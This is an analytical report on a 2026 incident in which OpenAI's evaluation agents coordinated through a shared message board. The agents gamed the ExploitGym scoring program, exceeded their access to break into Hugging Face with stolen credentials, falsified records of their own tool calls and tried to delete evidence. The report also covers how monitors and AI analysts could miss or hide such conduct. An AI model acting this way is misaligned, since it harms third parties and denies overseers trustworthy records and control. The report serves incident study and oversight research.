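OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's own records already contained transcripts of the attack. When it later selected transcripts for the investigators, it searched for Hugging Face's web address, among other terms. A similar search on 16 July would probably have found the attackers four days sooner, though it would also have returned harmless mentions of a very popular site.

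On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store finally led OpenAI to investigate. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model had found material that earlier agents left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Staff linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs within six hours. They saw a security problem inside OpenAI but no sign that it involved Hugging Face.

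OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence, and they connected the halves as soon as they compared them on 20 July. They did this through shared objects, much as a linking program would. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and reported this to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

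In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) conclude that OpenAI detected problems three times and either dismissed them or failed to escalate them. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It plans to set rules for which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

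### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face ran language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the days it would normally expect. It had first tried commercial models, including, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Opus, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

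Hugging Face's technical timeline followed on 27 July and covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes passages in which the company attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. The estimate of about 700 participating agents came later, from OpenAI's transcripts. A victim's log can show a coordinated attack without showing how many agents took part, which matters for deciding whether the capability was joint.

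Hugging Face also had to correct its account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, lists changes to the reported length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the identity of a third party whose system the agents had used. The company softened its statement that the agents were looking for an answer key, a motive that is hard to establish from commands alone.

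### Reducing twenty million entries

OpenAI's records included the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning, but there was far too much for anyone to read. The part of the package store that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of the list when an agent opened it. Filtering for those letters left about 1.2 million entries. Roughly 87% of these were pieces of about 5,900 files that agents had split up to send, and about 63,000 were individual messages.

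This filter could easily miss messages in another format, so they examined the remaining 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. They found no sign of deliberate communication. But in a random sample, more than 90% of the entries related to cheating on cyber tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the store. Misbehaviour was common enough in this log that even a small random sample would have revealed it if someone had taken one while the agents were running.

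The transcripts were harder to collect. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The original search terms had included the board's address, so the choice of terms alone doesn't explain the gap.

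OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's message entries. It returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 after removing overlaps. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI analyst traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be from about 86% to 97%.

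The fuller set changed their understanding of the case. They could now see who had written and read each message, and they learned that agents had altered some of the records of their own actions. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent. A second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 had adopted the name and become one of the board's main organisers.

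The completeness check would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever touching the main board, because both the transcripts and the test messages came from that board. Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging information elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets, but their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the communication. The copy of the board also dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the store. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed it but can't rule this out.

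The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, but agents had sometimes learned the time from a command or a web page. To put events in order, Wijk and colleagues used those moments as fixed points and estimated the times between them. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times and estimating them from neighbouring times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test overrepresents stretches of a transcript with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

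### Doubts about the AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use, or roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a human, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

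The researchers checked what they could but had to rely heavily on these reports, and they found serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

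GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the analysts may have deliberately misled the investigators. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lie but aren't confident that they would have caught one. They believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

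The agents' motives are particularly uncertain. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program, and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, but they did not have time to check these labels carefully, and most agents evidently had more than one motive.

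### Evidence of a joint capability

About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. (Leech and Fraser mistakenly give 533 as the number of attackers.) These numbers show that the agents were very willing to cooperate, but not that the attack needed more than one of them.

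Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. Most of the milestones they list come from the agents' projects to fool the scoring program, and the attack grew out of those projects. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that the program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to make the cheating look legitimate.

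In the strongest example, agents worked together to learn how OpenAI scored their answers. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not observe the scoring, however much time or skill it had. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board, where others could read it, after they had stopped. After several failures, and with help from perhaps a dozen agents, one of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring program. This fits the definition of a joint capability well because one agent had to finish and another had to be there to read the message.

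Other experiments carried a high risk of ending an agent's run. Agents that were nearly out of budget volunteered for them, sometimes under pressure from others, and the remaining agents learned from the results. An agent working alone could have tried the same experiments, but its run might have ended before it could use what it learned.

The evidence for a joint capability is weaker in the break-in at Hugging Face. One agent found the credentials and later got the server to disclose files, while another was the first to run commands there, but either agent might have managed both steps with more time. OpenAI also writes that "an instance" of its research model was responsible for the main chain of the compromise. If this means a single agent, it is evidence against a joint capability, but OpenAI may be using the phrase loosely. In May, an agent in a training run with internet access had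 already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file, so at least the first step did not require more than one agent.

Nobody ran a controlled comparison. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were without further experiments. They had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had restricted, and Hugging Face had by then fixed the flaws that let the agents in. Useful baselines would include one agent with the group's whole budget, or the same agents without a board. Running them would now require both the model and a copy of Hugging Face's old systems.

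OpenAI may still have data for a rough comparison of agents that used the board with agents that didn't. Tens of thousands of agents ran in the same evaluation, and most never found the board. If hundreds of agents with similar tasks and budgets got onto the internet on their own and none broke into Hugging Face, that would support the claim that the board was necessary. The agents would have to be matched carefully, because those on the board were not typical. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 22% that no model had solved, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The investigators could not make this comparison because they received only transcripts from agents that had contact with the board or showed signs of intrusion.

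Speed is a more plausible joint advantage. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, shared working code and took assignments from coordinators. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the second PHASEONE agent. A single agent would probably have taken much longer, which could have given Hugging Face time to respond. But coordination also produced conflicts and duplicated effort, and by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program. They didn't need one, because OpenAI had not set up the check they feared and would have accepted the flags they had already calculated.

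### Altered records

The two main reports appear to conflict on whether the agents' own logs are reliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the record of a tool call was false. In one test, the transcript showed a harmless command and a result that command could not have produced. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they found by other means.

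The grader in this evaluation checked only whether an agent had submitted the right flag, so a false entry in the transcript could not have affected the grade.

The claim about monitors is harder to reconcile. It would be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record, made somewhere the agents couldn't reach, but OpenAI describes no such record. If the monitors read the same kind of transcript as the investigators, they would have seen the same false results. OpenAI could also mean that the false entries would not have misled a monitor. That is plausible for the cases found so far, because they were small, obvious tests and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the logs were unaffected. OpenAI probably knew about the finding, because Wijk and colleagues sent it a draft based on the fuller set of transcripts a week before both reports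 came out.

OpenAI can support its claim as worded only if it has a second log or is using "affected" in a narrow sense. It could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with an independent record of what the machines ran, if one exists.

Neither report found a case in which an agent succeeded in rewriting earlier entries in its transcript. Both found that the agents were trying to fool automated scoring and showed little interest in deceiving human investigators. The agents generally did not try to disguise their written reasoning, so it often revealed what they were doing even when the record of an action was false. Investigators can't count on agents leaving their reasoning undisguised in future cases.

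### Whether single steps looked dangerous

Many steps in this attack were visibly dangerous, unlike the harmless-looking parts that local monitors miss. After the incident, OpenAI applied its product's automatic reviewer, which examines risky tool calls one at a time, to a set of the agents' runs. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. Noticing that something was wrong therefore did not require linking the agents' logs, even though the attack itself may have needed many agents.

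OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results come from tests after the event, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate for either. That rate matters because the agents were in a hacking evaluation. OpenAI's product filters would have flagged work on the ExploitGym tasks themselves, so an alarm about hacking would not have shown whether an agent was doing its assignment or attacking another company. A useful monitor would have had to detect that the target was out of bounds. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that it was, which may be why OpenAI now relies on monitoring that reasoning.

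Staff also have to act on a flag. On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board but let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause an experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Linking the logs would still have helped staff judge how serious the problem was. Someone reviewing each step separately might have filed hundreds of reports of agents breaking their rules, whereas the board showed that the agents were working on the same attack. The board also contained earlier, less obviously dangerous steps, such as requests for help and offers to share files.

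The incident offers little guidance on finding rare combinations. The agents on the board probably made up more than 1% of those in the evaluation, whereas the clinics' supplier example had one leak in a million groups. The agents also influenced one another, so statistically they are closer to one large event than to 1,200 independent ones.

### What outsiders found in public

Some of the evidence was on public websites. In September 2026, a group of researchers and software developers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which uses no internal logs. Three of them had learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents tried to use their startup's product in June. While looking for other traces, they found a series of short web links, each leading to a page with a fragment of code and a pointer to the next link. Together, the fragments formed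 a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network.

They then scanned millions of addresses to collect links that the same service had created during the attack, and within about two weeks had reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. This is the same approach as following objects through a provenance graph, except that the agents had written the links between the pieces themselves. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched artefacts from its own investigation and said that the contents duplicated what it had. It already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but not about this list of links. The links had been publicly accessible for more than two months, and some contained credentials, which Hugging Face had revoked in July.

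The recovered material included details that neither company had published. For example, agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation and tried to use other companies' language models through Hugging Face's services. Swarm traces also reports attempts to delete evidence. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because agents may delete files for other reasons.

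The gaps in the public traces are the opposite of those in OpenAI's transcripts. The traces preserve code that agents could no longer alter through OpenAI's systems. However, they record what agents tried to run, which is not always what ran. They also lack the surrounding reasoning, so it is often unclear which agent wrote a piece of code or how many agents used it.
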